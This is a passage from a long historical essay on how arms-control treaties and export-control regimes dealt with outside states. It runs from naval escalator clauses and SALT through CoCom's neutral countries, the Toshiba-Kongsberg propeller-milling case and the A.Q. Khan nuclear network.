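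| | Article 21 (1930) | Article 25 (1936) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Outsider's construction affects a party's security, in that party's opinion | Outsider's ship exceeds the treaty's limits |
| Delay | None | Three months |
| Consultation | After the increase is allowed | Before it is allowed |
| Other parties' rights | Proportionate increase in the same category | Departure from the limits, subject to any new agreement |

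The tighter trigger required evidence that an outsider had no duty to supply. By early 1938 there were persistent reports that Japan was building battleships above the limit. On 5 February Britain, France and the United States asked Japan about its plans. In a note quoted in a chronology on ibiblio, they warned that without explicit assurances they would have to treat the reports as authentic. Japan refused to disclose its plans. In its reply, printed in Papers Past's *Details Refused*, it said it saw "no logical reasoning" in assuming that a country that withholds information must be building oversized ships. It offered instead to discuss limits on the size of whole fleets.

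In *500.A15A5 Construction/127* (Hull, 1938), a telegram of 8 March, Secretary of State Cordell Hull admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He thought that Japan's silence endangered American security, and that Article 26, on changes of circumstances, gave a safer legal basis than Article 25 for exceeding the size limit. But that basis was uncertain, because Article 26 refers only to departures from a party's annual building programme.

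The parties used Article 25 anyway. In *500.A15A5 Construction/133*, Hull proposed wording in which Japan's refusal "leaves no alternative" but to accept the reports. Britain and the United States sent their formal notices at the end of March.

The reports were true. Japan had laid down the Yamato in November 1937, a ship of roughly 65,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The parties had correctly presumed guilt from Japan's silence, but they would have presumed the same of an outsider that stayed silent only because it valued secrecy. A government could also use this presumption as an excuse to build ships it wanted anyway.

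They then had to decide what upper limit to set, if any. Hull wanted none. At a meeting in London on 12 April, which Kennedy reported in *500.A15A5 Construction/154*, the French delegation feared that having no limit would encourage other European navies to build, perhaps in smaller ships too. The British argued that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none.

On 30 June the three governments agreed on a limit of 45,000 tons and kept the gun limit at 16 inches. The First Lord, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure they could agree on (Hansard, *HC Deb 30 June 1938*, 1938). Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the present, and hoped that other European powers would do the same. It changed its separate naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union to match.

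The case for the escalator clause is that without it, Britain might not have accepted Part III in 1930 while France and Italy were free to build. The United States would probably have left the treaty in 1938 rather than keep to 35,000 tons. Instead, the parties kept a common limit and continued to exchange building plans. Italy joined the new arrangement in December 1938, according to the treaty record in the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

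However, Japan had raised the limit for every country in the treaty, including those that had no quarrel with Japan. Hansard records that an MP warned of this when Parliament debated the agreements. He objected that if Japan exceeded the limits, the Soviet Union could follow in the Far East after simply notifying Britain. The new limit also did not make the parties safe from Japan, whose battleship Yamato exceeded it by about 20,000 tons.

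The clause gave Japan this influence, but it did not create the danger. Without an escalator, the United States would have had to choose between leaving the treaty and accepting smaller battleships than Japan's. The clause's design affected how much of the treaty survived, because three months of consultation gave Britain and France time to argue for a ceiling, which the 1930 procedure would not have given them. But the ceiling was high enough to allow almost any battleship the parties were planning, and it soon ceased to matter after war began in Europe in 1939.

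### Counting the allies' submarines

During the Cold War, the outsiders that worried Moscow were America's allies. The Interim Agreement of May 1972, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the missile forces of the United States and the Soviet Union for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union up to 62 modern missile submarines and the United States up to 44. Britain and France also had such submarines, but the agreement did not limit theirs.

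On 17 May, shortly before the signing, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov said in a formal statement that the Soviet Union accepted a combined total of up to 50 modern submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies. The American share was 41 submarines and 656 launchers, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. He said that if the allies exceeded the number of submarines they had in service or under construction at the signing, the Soviet Union would have the right to a "corresponding increase".

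This was an escalator clause that only the Soviet side had accepted. The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, answered on 24 May that the United States did not accept the validity of the Soviet considerations. Both men repeated their positions on 26 May, the day of the signing. The two governments therefore signed the agreement while disagreeing about whether British or French submarines could change its limits.

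Both positions had merit. A Soviet city was in as much danger from a French missile as from an American one, and a limit on American submarines alone would have been worth less if new allied submarines replaced them. But the United States could not bind France, which had left NATO's military command in 1966 and controlled its own weapons. Accepting the Soviet claim would have let France raise the limit on Soviet forces by its own decision. It would also have let the United States and the Soviet Union bargain over the British and French deterrents.

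A decade later, the Soviet Union again sought to have British and French missiles counted, this time in talks on medium-range missiles in Europe. In December 1982, Yuri Andropov offered to cut Soviet missiles there to 162, the number he attributed to Britain and France. The United States again refused. The Soviet Union eventually dropped the demand, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 did not limit British or French forces. The Soviet Union could give way because its own arsenal was so much larger than theirs.

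### Arming an outsider

A party can also use an outsider to get around its own limits. The naval powers tried to prevent this. Article XV of the Washington Treaty (in a print held by the National Library of New Zealand) barred shipyards in member countries from building warships for non-members that exceeded the treaty's limits. Article 22 of the 1936 treaty went further and prohibited any transfer of a warship or submarine to a foreign navy, with an exception for auxiliary vessels.

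The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles, followed the stricter model. Under Article IX, each promised not to transfer such systems or their components to other states or deploy them outside its own territory. An agreed statement extended the ban on transfers to blueprints and technical descriptions prepared specially for building them.

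The ban in Article IX was easy for both sides to accept because neither had an ally that depended on it for missile defences. But Britain relied on the United States for the Polaris missiles its submarines carried, and in April 1972 the United States put on record that Article IX set no precedent for offensive weapons.

In the negotiations for SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, the Soviets wanted an explicit ban on arms transfers to other states. The United States would accept only Article XII, a promise "not to circumvent the provisions of this Treaty, through any other state or states", or in any other manner. The article doesn't define circumvention, so the two sides could disagree about whether a particular sale was allowed. If Washington sold Britain a new missile for a British submarine, Moscow could object that the sale added to the forces facing it,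 and Washington could reply that it was helping an ally maintain a deterrent that predated the treaty.

The American government promptly assured NATO that SALT II's article on circumvention would not disturb existing cooperation with allies or rule out help with modernisation, and that transfers would not automatically count as circumvention. In July 1980 it agreed to sell Britain the Trident missile, a longer-range replacement for Polaris. The United States and the Soviet Union said for several years that they would respect SALT II's limits, but the treaty never came into force, so no body set up by it had to decide whether such transfers were circumvention.

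The START I treaty of 1991 dealt with the problem more directly by banning transfers of strategic offensive arms to third states, except under patterns of cooperation that already existed when the parties signed. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, used the same approach. The exemption protected Britain's Trident arrangements, while the ban limited new arrangements. This rule was less complete than Article IX, but both sides could tell in advance which transfers it was likely to allow. Negotiators of a compute agreement would face a similar choice over allies that already rely on imported chips.

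### Chinese missiles and the end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China never joined, and in the following decades it built a large force of such missiles. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, then head of American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of China's land-based missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member.

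Russia was also uneasy about countries outside the treaty. In October 2007 Moscow and Washington jointly invited all countries to consider giving up these missiles, without success. A country outside the treaty with hundreds of useful missiles had little reason to destroy them to preserve an agreement between two larger nuclear powers.

The United States cited Russia's conduct as its legal ground for leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Since 2014 it had accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The NATO allies supported the accusation in December 2018, but Russia denied that the missile had the banned range. The United States gave notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

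China's influence on the decision to leave is harder to measure. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that he meant to leave the treaty, he named China as well as Russia. The day after the treaty ended, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he wanted to place medium-range missiles in Asia. These statements show that the administration saw a military benefit in leaving that was unrelated to Russian compliance, but not that it would have left if Russia had been complying. Russia's violation was a sufficient legal reason to leave, and China's missiles made it less attractive to spend years trying to bring Russia back into compliance.

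The INF Treaty had no escalator clause, so a party that wanted the banned missiles to counter China had to leave the treaty or do without them. An exception for Asia would have been hard to police, because these missiles are mobile and can be moved to another region. China built up its missiles in response to its own concerns, especially Taiwan and American forces in the Pacific, and the loss of a treaty between two other countries was at most a side effect.

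### Replacing New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, under its counting rules. In 2020 the Trump administration tried to include China in any successor treaty. China refused, and one of its diplomats said in July that China would be happy to take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. The Biden administration extended the treaty for five years in 2021 without China. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

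By then China's arsenal was growing quickly, and the Pentagon estimated that it had passed 600 warheads by 2024 and would exceed 1,000 by 2030. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal successor. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that week that real arms control now had to include China. Beijing again declined, saying that its forces were nowhere near as large as those of the United States and Russia. Russia has said that a wider negotiation should include Britain and France, which revives the Soviet argument of 1972.

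An escalator clause would work poorly in this case. Suppose Russia insists on equality with the United States, so that U = R, where U and R are their limits. If the United States also insists on matching Russia and China together, it needs U = R + C, where C is the number of Chinese warheads. No pair of limits satisfies both conditions unless C is zero. Under a rule like Article 21, the United States could raise its limit by C, but Russia could then do the same, and the American shortfall would return.

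This assumes that the United States needs as many warheads as its two rivals combined, which many arms-control advocates dispute. A country can deter two opponents with fewer weapons than they have in total if enough of its own would survive an attack. If American planners accepted that, a new treaty with Russia could set a ceiling that includes a fixed allowance for China's growth. Otherwise, a bilateral limit would last only while China's arsenal was small enough to ignore.

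## Cold War technology controls and the neutral countries

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their limits on exports to the Soviet bloc through the Paris-based Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Unlike the naval powers, which had limited themselves, CoCom's members withheld goods from a rival that had no say. The potential spoilers were therefore other suppliers, above all the neutral countries of Europe.

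### How CoCom worked

NATO couldn't match the Soviet bloc in troops and tanks, so in the early 1950s it decided to rely on better technology. It then had to keep that technology, including dual-use goods such as computers and machine tools, from the other side. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), an expert panel's study of American export controls, CoCom had 17 members by 1990: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

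CoCom was an informal forum that was not based on a treaty. Its members agreed on which countries to restrict and kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods. Each government had to write the lists into its own law and police its own exporters.

A company that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet Union for civilian use applied to its own government. For more sensitive goods, that government had to ask CoCom for an exception, and any member's objection blocked the sale. Changes to the lists also required unanimity. *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 National Academies report, called this sensible for adding items but harmful for removing them. One member could keep an item on the list after the others had stopped believing in the restriction, and the others might then enforce it carelessly.

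### Neutral countries as routes and suppliers

Sweden, Austria and Switzerland had advanced industries, traded freely with the West and had no duty to follow CoCom's export control lists. A CoCom member could license the export of a computer to a Swedish buyer, who might then resell it to the Soviet Union.

In November 1983 West German customs officers in Hamburg seized parts of a VAX 11/782, a powerful American computer, from a ship bound for Sweden. Swedish customs seized more of the equipment in Helsingborg. The computer had first gone from the United States to a business in South Africa linked to Richard Müller, a West German dealer, and American officials believed its final destination was the Soviet Union. The seizures succeeded only because the customs service of Sweden, a neutral country, chose to help.

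CoCom members tried to prevent such resale with paperwork. Before a sale, the buyer's government could issue an import certificate, usually promising that the goods would not go on to a restricted country. After the goods arrived, the same government could confirm delivery. But the members asked only a handful of outside countries for these documents, and few of them checked on the buyers. The 1987 panel called the surveillance of exports to third countries the weakest link in the system.

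Certificates also did not cover goods that the neutrals made themselves. Some non-members agreed to control the resale of goods from CoCom countries, but most refused to restrict their own equivalent products. A Swedish factory could therefore fill orders that a German one had to refuse. The panel concluded that CoCom might be able to control only goods that few friendly non-members could produce, and that it would have to keep updating its lists as those countries' industries advanced.

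The panel also warned that a country that refused to join a wider system of controls could profit as an "island of unrestricted trading activity". It thought that only strict limits on exports to that country could prevent this.

### Conditions that followed American goods

The United States restricted what could be done with some products even after they had left the country. A foreign company might need Washington's permission to resell American equipment abroad, or to export its own products if they contained American parts or technology. Washington could also publicly list companies that diverted goods and deny them American exports. The United States now applies a similar control to advanced chips through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology.

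Many foreign companies ignored these conditions, especially when a product had little American content. Their governments often rejected the legal claim and would not help enforce it. The National Academies panel of 1987 doubted that American officials could stop questionable sales from a distance if the local government could not. It also noted that the allies made equally sophisticated goods, so American conditions could not make up for weak controls in those countries. Strict conditions could also drive business to the countries with the weakest controls.

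### Easier licences for cooperative outsiders

Section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act, the main American law on dual-use exports, offered outsiders a reward. A country with controls comparable to CoCom's would receive licensing treatment similar to a member's. CoCom looked for five things:

- import certificates and proof of delivery
- control over the re-export of listed goods from CoCom countries
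- control over the country's own exports of listed goods
- cooperation with checks on buyers before and after shipment
- help with enforcement, including in free-trade zones and on goods in transit

Washington granted the benefits in stages as a country put these measures in place. The National Academies study of 1991 gives the dates for nine benefits, three of which appear here:

| Country | Licence decisions within 15 days, extendable to 30 | Re-export of less advanced goods to China without US approval | General licence for goods that needed only notification to CoCom | Benefits received, of nine |
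|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | August 1987 | August 1987 | July 1989 | 8 |
| Finland | August 1987 | November 1988 | July 1989 | 8 |
| Austria | March 1988 | December 1987 | None | 4 |
| Sweden | None | None | None | 3 |
| Singapore | None | None | None | 2 |

The study rated only a few of the nine as significantly valuable, mainly the broadest general licences and the freedom to re-export. Sweden and Singapore had received none of these, so they had cooperated either for very little in return or for other reasons. Sweden, for instance, was developing its Gripen fighter around an engine based on an American design, so it needed Washington's trust regardless of what it received under section 5(k).

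The reward was also limited because it came from one supplier. Most CoCom governments rarely restricted sales of dual-use goods to neutral countries, so they had no special treatment to offer or withdraw. The study found "no real penalty for noncooperation". A Swiss manufacturer that tired of American licensing could look for a German or Japanese supplier.

In 1987, the agreements with the European neutrals covered selected goods from CoCom countries and mostly left out the neutrals' own products. None came close to meeting the full American conditions. But by 1990, Switzerland and Finland had nearly the same licensing treatment as CoCom members, and Austria was expecting it. These records of agreements and licences show which governments had satisfied Washington, but not how much controlled technology still reached the Soviet Union.

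The 1987 panel judged CoCom as a whole "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect". *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) cites an estimate, made by a consultant for the panel, that the American controls cost the U.S. economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. The later study traced industry's complaints almost entirely to controls that the United States imposed and its allies did not.

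### The Siberian pipeline

In December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law. The Reagan administration blamed Moscow and restricted exports of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 the administration extended the restrictions to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. Several European manufacturers had already signed contracts to supply equipment for the pipeline.

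European governments told their companies to deliver despite the American controls. Britain and France used what Wallerstein and Snyder call "blocking statutes", laws that forbid companies to comply with another country's rules. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to ship its compressors, and Washington responded by cutting the subsidiary off from American goods and technology. Its managers faced punishment from one government for obeying the other. Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November 1982, announcing that the allies had agreed to work out a common approach to trade with the Soviet bloc, but France denied being party to such an agreement.

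The allies in Early's sanctions data often let private traders undercut American policy, but in the dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline they openly ordered companies to do so. They wanted the gas, and although they had accepted CoCom's purpose of denying the Soviet Union military technology, they had not agreed to punish it over Poland.

The pipeline dispute damaged American efforts to extend American law abroad much more than it damaged CoCom. According to Wallerstein and Snyder, the dispute made leading CoCom members suspicious of American motives for years. No other member later agreed to require permission for re-exports or to carry out intrusive checks on buyers. Yet the members held high-level meetings in 1983, during the dispute, and in 1985, and they settled a ten-year argument over which computers to restrict. The 1987 panel attributed this cooperation to the allies' continuing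 agreement that Soviet use of Western technology was a military threat.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The most notorious leak of the 1980s came from companies in two member states. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken, 1988), a Norwegian study based on published sources, traces it to the autumn of 1979, when a Soviet trade organisation asked a small Japanese trading company to find a supplier of large milling machines. Toshiba Machine, a Toshiba subsidiary, agreed to supply four for about $17 million. The Soviet buyers insisted on control units from Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer.

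Each machine was two storeys high and could shape ship propellers up to 11 metres across. It could move along nine axes at once to cut complex curves accurately. CoCom's rules allowed the export of only two-axis controllers. Toshiba Machine therefore declared a simpler model for use by an electricity utility, and Kongsberg declared a two-axis controller but supplied a nine-axis one. Neither country's customs service was equipped to check. The machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and 1984.

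King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) lists another four machines, with five axes, which Toshiba Machine disguised as drilling equipment and sold for $10.7 million. Kongsberg's share is less certain, because Wicken puts its contract at about $2 million and King's College London puts its business at $10.4 million.

In December 1985 a former employee of the trading company reported the sale to CoCom, allegedly after demanding money for his silence. According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account, Japan rejected American allegations several times before admitting the violation in mid-1987.

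Norwegian police found that Kongsberg had illegally sold more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987, though most controlled three axes and added little to Soviet capabilities. Wicken gives several reasons for the sales. The division that made the systems was close to bankruptcy, so it had little to lose. It specialised in advanced systems that it could not legally sell in the East, and many European engineers thought the rules existed to protect American industry.

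Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reported on an inquiry by lawyers for Toshiba Machine's parent company, Toshiba. They found that Toshiba Machine had refused a similar Soviet order in the mid-1970s, then seen a French company apparently fill it. The finding may have been convenient for Toshiba, but it is a plausible account of how an agreement among suppliers can break down, because a company that believes its competitors are cheating sees no point in losing the sale.

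### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

American politicians claimed that the machines, by making smoother propellers, had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to one-twentieth of its previous level. One estimate put the cost of new detection equipment at $30 billion. King's College London collected figures for the damage ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion.

Wicken gives several reasons for doubt:

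- Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1960s. Norwegian defence researchers estimated that many small improvements halved the noise about every three years. At that rate, a twentyfold reduction takes about 13 years without any single breakthrough.
- Propellers were only one source of noise. Wicken argues that a nuclear submarine's machinery was probably the loudest.
- The US Navy secretary, John Lehman, gave much of the blame to the spy ring led by John Walker, a Navy warrant officer, which had passed secrets to Moscow for 17 years.
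- Soviet workers could probably finish quiet propellers by hand, and American manufacturers still did much of this work manually.

Norwegian officials accepted that the machines had done harm, but thought they had done it by increasing the number of good propellers the Soviet Union could produce. The Soviet Union had about 300 submarines to equip, so the machines could have saved it years. This effect is serious and much more credible than the twentyfold claim. However, Wicken could not settle the question because much of the evidence on submarine noise was secret.

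The people making the larger claims also used them to advance other goals. According to *The Toshiba Case*, Defense Department officials leaked intelligence on the sale to argue for more spending on submarines, and members of Congress used it to feed anger at Japan over the trade deficit.

### The penalties

In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen (about $15,700) and gave two executives suspended sentences. The convictions covered only parts and software supplied later, because the time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had run out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The Japanese government's one-year ban on the company's exports to communist countries was much harsher, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company.

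Congress wanted to impose its own penalties, but the Reagan administration resisted, arguing in a September 1987 paper in the CIA's archive that mandatory sanctions would reduce support abroad for better controls. Congress passed the sanctions anyway in August 1988, and an executive order put them into effect that December. The order, held by the National Archives, barred government contracts with Toshiba Machine, its parent and two Kongsberg companies for three years. It also restricted imports, and both measures had exceptions.

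### Buying cooperation and compelling it

American pressure achieved more in the Toshiba–Kongsberg case than in the pipeline dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba* reports that Japan tightened its export law and doubled the number of investigators monitoring sensitive exports. One reason the pressure worked was that Toshiba had a large American market to lose. Just as important, the sales had broken Japanese and Norwegian rules, so Washington was asking both governments to enforce a policy they already accepted. In the pipeline dispute, it had asked governments to break contracts they supported.

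Compelling another country also depends on having something it cannot get elsewhere. In the early 1950s Western Europe needed American aid, and the Battle Act threatened to end it for any country that would not help control strategic exports. That threat weakened as Europe recovered. In 1987 Lew Allen, who chaired the National Academy of Sciences panel, said in *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* that "the U.S. alone can control very few items". He gave supercomputers as an example of an exception, and some of today's chipmaking tools may be another.

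Washington relied more on inducements with the neutral countries, which had accepted no common policy. These countries were more willing to control other countries' goods than their own, probably because this hurt their industries less and helped keep Western suppliers willing to sell to them. A reward large enough to persuade them to control their own goods would have had to come from all the main suppliers.

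Much of what Washington offered was relief from its own restrictions. The restrictions therefore gave it something to offer, but only to companies that had been obeying them. If every CoCom member had restricted exports to uncooperative neutrals, those countries would have lost far more by refusing to cooperate. But the members would have had to give up sales to friendly countries, which most of them had shown little wish to do.

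## The Khan network and nuclear supplier controls

CoCom's lists included nuclear items, but efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons relied mostly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, from 1975, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Firms outside both arrangements could make or forward what members withheld, a weakness that neutral countries had already exposed in CoCom. Pakistan, one of the buyers that the exporters tried to restrict, also became a supplier. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran its uranium enrichment programme, built a network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

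The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. Members may export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce or use it, to a country without nuclear weapons only under *safeguards*. These are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the material stays in peaceful use. The treaty doesn't bind non-members, which in the early 1970s included India, Pakistan, Israel and France.

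In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Canada had supplied the reactor that helped produce the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water. According to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), the reactor had no safeguards, partly because Canada had agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed.

### A club that needed France

Even before India's test, American officials worried about France, a major exporter outside the treaty. A March 1974 government report warned that other exporters might ignore common rules if they feared that France would "undercut them" by selling without safeguards (in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, 2014). West Germany would attend a suppliers' meeting only if all the key suppliers did, and Japan was unlikely to join without France.

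France was therefore a hold-out in a strong bargaining position. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, promised that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. France then joined Britain, Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany in London in April 1975.

These terms weakened the rules. Canada wanted *full-scope safeguards*, under which a buyer opens all its nuclear facilities to inspection, not just those that use the imported goods. France refused because this would have imposed the NPT's obligations on countries that had rejected the treaty. The guidelines the group agreed on in late 1975 required safeguards only on exports from a "trigger list" of nuclear goods and technology, and on some of what buyers produced with them.

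The club became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 member governments. Its own account, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), sets out how the guidelines work today:

- They are not legally binding. Each government applies them through its own law and decides on its own export licences.
- Before a sale of trigger-list goods, the buyer's government gives formal assurances. It also promises not to pass on the most sensitive items without the seller's consent.
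- When a member refuses to license a dual-use export, it notifies the others, who must consult it before approving such a sale themselves. This makes it harder for one member to backfill what another has withheld.
- Since 2004 the guidelines have also included a "catch-all" for unlisted goods that may be meant for a nuclear weapons programme.

A country outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group makes promises under this system only when it buys from a member, so Pakistan could sell centrifuges it had built itself without breaking the group's rules.

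### How Pakistan bought around the list

The early guidelines had no catch-all and no list of dual-use goods, and Pakistan took advantage of both gaps. In 1974 Khan gave Pakistan centrifuge designs from URENCO, a European enrichment company. Centrifuges enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for bombs. Khan returned home in 1975 to run its centrifuge programme and bought ordinary industrial goods from companies in URENCO's supply chain. By 1978 Pakistan had working centrifuges.

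Britain had noticed one of these purchases as early as 1976, when Pakistan was looking for inverters, electrical devices with many industrial uses. According to Stewart, the British government responded slowly. In October 1978 a trade official accepted a control on inverters but still had misgivings about its effect on other exports. Britain then asked five countries that made inverters to restrict them too, and approached six more that might make them. It did not approach a third group, including India, China and South Korea, that could have made them if they wished.

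The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) did not meet between September 1977 and 1991, largely because members could not agree on full-scope safeguards and France feared that developing countries would object to another meeting. Stewart blames this gap for the slow and uneven controls on dual-use goods. Regular meetings would probably have helped, but they would not have removed the commercial objections to controls. Britain also had diplomatic reasons to avoid raising Pakistan's programme with the Soviet Union, an NSG member.

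The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War gave members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) a reason to strengthen export controls. France joined the NPT in 1992. Khan had already begun selling nuclear technology when, in the same year, the NSG made full-scope safeguards a condition for new exports to countries without nuclear weapons and created its dual-use list.

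### The network

Iranian officials made the first major deal in a Dubai hotel room in 1987, paying about $3 million for a set of designs, according to openDemocracy. Iran struggled to use them and returned in 1993 for machines and parts. Khan also sold to North Korea, and in the 1990s he took on Libya, his largest customer. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* puts Libya's order at a full plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which needed about a million parts.

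No single workshop could fill such an order discreetly, so Khan relied on middlemen. The best-known was B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met Khan while selling air conditioning to his laboratory. In the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004), Tahir describes a network without a rigid hierarchy. Only some suppliers knew what the parts were probably for.

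In 2001 Tahir brought an order to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian company whose factory near Kuala Lumpur had about 30 permanent staff. The order was worth around 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million at the time). SCOPE sent four shipments of parts to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The police concluded that its managers believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

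The Malaysian police also concluded that SCOPE had broken no Malaysian law, because the country's atomic energy act did not cover the parts it made. The police are not a neutral source on a Malaysian company, but other evidence supports their reading of the law. NTI, an American nonproliferation organisation, describes inadequate export controls in Malaysia and a tendency across Southeast Asia to put economic growth ahead of concerns about trafficking.

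The police added, with some justice, that most of the middlemen came from European countries that belonged to the NSG:

| Country | Part in the supply to Libya | In the NPT in 2003 | In the NSG in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Khan's base and a reported source of centrifuges | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Trading base in Dubai | Yes | No |
| Malaysia | SCOPE's workshop | Yes | No |
| Britain, Germany, Switzerland | Home countries of several alleged middlemen | Yes | Yes |
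| Turkey | Alleged suppliers of electrical equipment | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | Equipment for the enrichment plant | Yes | Yes |

The network included people and companies in NSG member states as well as outsiders, so bringing Malaysia and the Emirates into the NSG would have closed only part of the gap. The Toshiba and Kongsberg sales had similarly come from inside CoCom.

### Khan's profit and Pakistan's knowledge

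There is good evidence that Khan's network sold for money, but much less evidence of how much he kept. Tahir told the police that Khan had asked him in 1994 or 1995 to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. He said an Iranian paid about $3 million for them in cash, which was kept in the Dubai apartment Khan used on his visits. openDemocracy reports the same sum for the 1987 designs, so there may have been two payments, or both accounts may describe the same one. Tahir was also a suspect, so he had a reason to shift responsibility to Khan.

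Whether the Pakistani state knew about the network is still in dispute. In a televised confession in February 2004, Khan said that he had acted without the government's permission, and President Musharraf pardoned him the next day. In 2008 Khan withdrew the confession and said that the army had known of a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea. The government denied this. Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question him.

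Tahir's account doesn't settle whether Pakistan's leaders approved the transfers. He said Khan had told him that uranium and centrifuges were flown directly from Pakistan to Libya in about 2001. Khan could hardly have flown such cargo out of the country without help from some officials. But the account is second-hand, and the help could have come from officers who had been bribed, or from guards who trusted a national hero, without any decision by the country's leaders.

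Whether Khan acted alone or with his government's approval would affect the remedy. Police can pursue a private smuggler, but a government that approves the sales has to be deterred or offered something to stop. Washington, which needed Musharraf's help in Afghanistan, accepted his pardon of Khan. Early found similar political protection for American allies that undercut sanctions.

### The BBC China

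American intelligence had been tracking Khan since the late 1990s, according to Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb*. Sanger and Bonner wrote in the New York Times that the CIA had penetrated the Malaysian factory and that spy satellites followed its cargo to Dubai. The cargo was loaded there onto the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. On 4 October 2003 the authorities searched the ship in Taranto, Italy, and removed five containers of centrifuge parts.

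Tahir claimed that another consignment for Libya's programme stayed on the ship after the seizure, and that he sent a further one through Dubai two weeks later without trouble. However, the case led investigators to a branch of the network in South Africa. Police raided it in September 2004 and found a system designed to run 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

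In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The Los Angeles Times credits the seizure with spurring that decision, but BBC News points out that Libya had already opened talks with the United States and Britain about abandoning them. The seizure therefore can't explain why the talks began, though it probably gave the two governments more leverage by proving what Libya had bought.

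### Stopping ships without a new law

On 31 May 2003, four months before the search in Taranto, President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), under which states cooperate to intercept shipments related to weapons of mass destruction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018), the initiative creates no new legal framework, so participants use their existing powers, mostly within their own territory. Some also sign agreements that let one country board ships registered in another.

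An incident in December 2002 showed the limits of those powers. Spanish and American forces stopped the So San, a ship carrying 15 Scud missiles from North Korea to Yemen. The boarding was legal because the ship was not in the North Korean registry. But another report by the Congressional Research Service explains that the forces had no legal basis to seize the missiles, so they let the ship go. It was unclear whether the PSI would have changed the outcome.

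The Council on Foreign Relations judged PSI a success, crediting it with more than two dozen interceptions. Governments keep most of these operations secret, so outsiders can't easily check how many would have happened anyway. The interception of the BBC China was described at a 2005 U.S. House of Representatives hearing as PSI's most high-profile operation. But the intelligence work had begun years before PSI, and Germany and Italy could have cooperated without it.

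PSI also depends on consent, so a smuggler can choose routes and ships that the participants have no power to block. China, Indonesia, India and Malaysia questioned its legality.

### A duty for every state

In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate" laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the means of delivering them, out of the hands of non-state actors. States must also control related materials, including their export and transit. On paper, this removed the problem of countries outside the supplier controls, because the resolution binds every UN member, including Pakistan.

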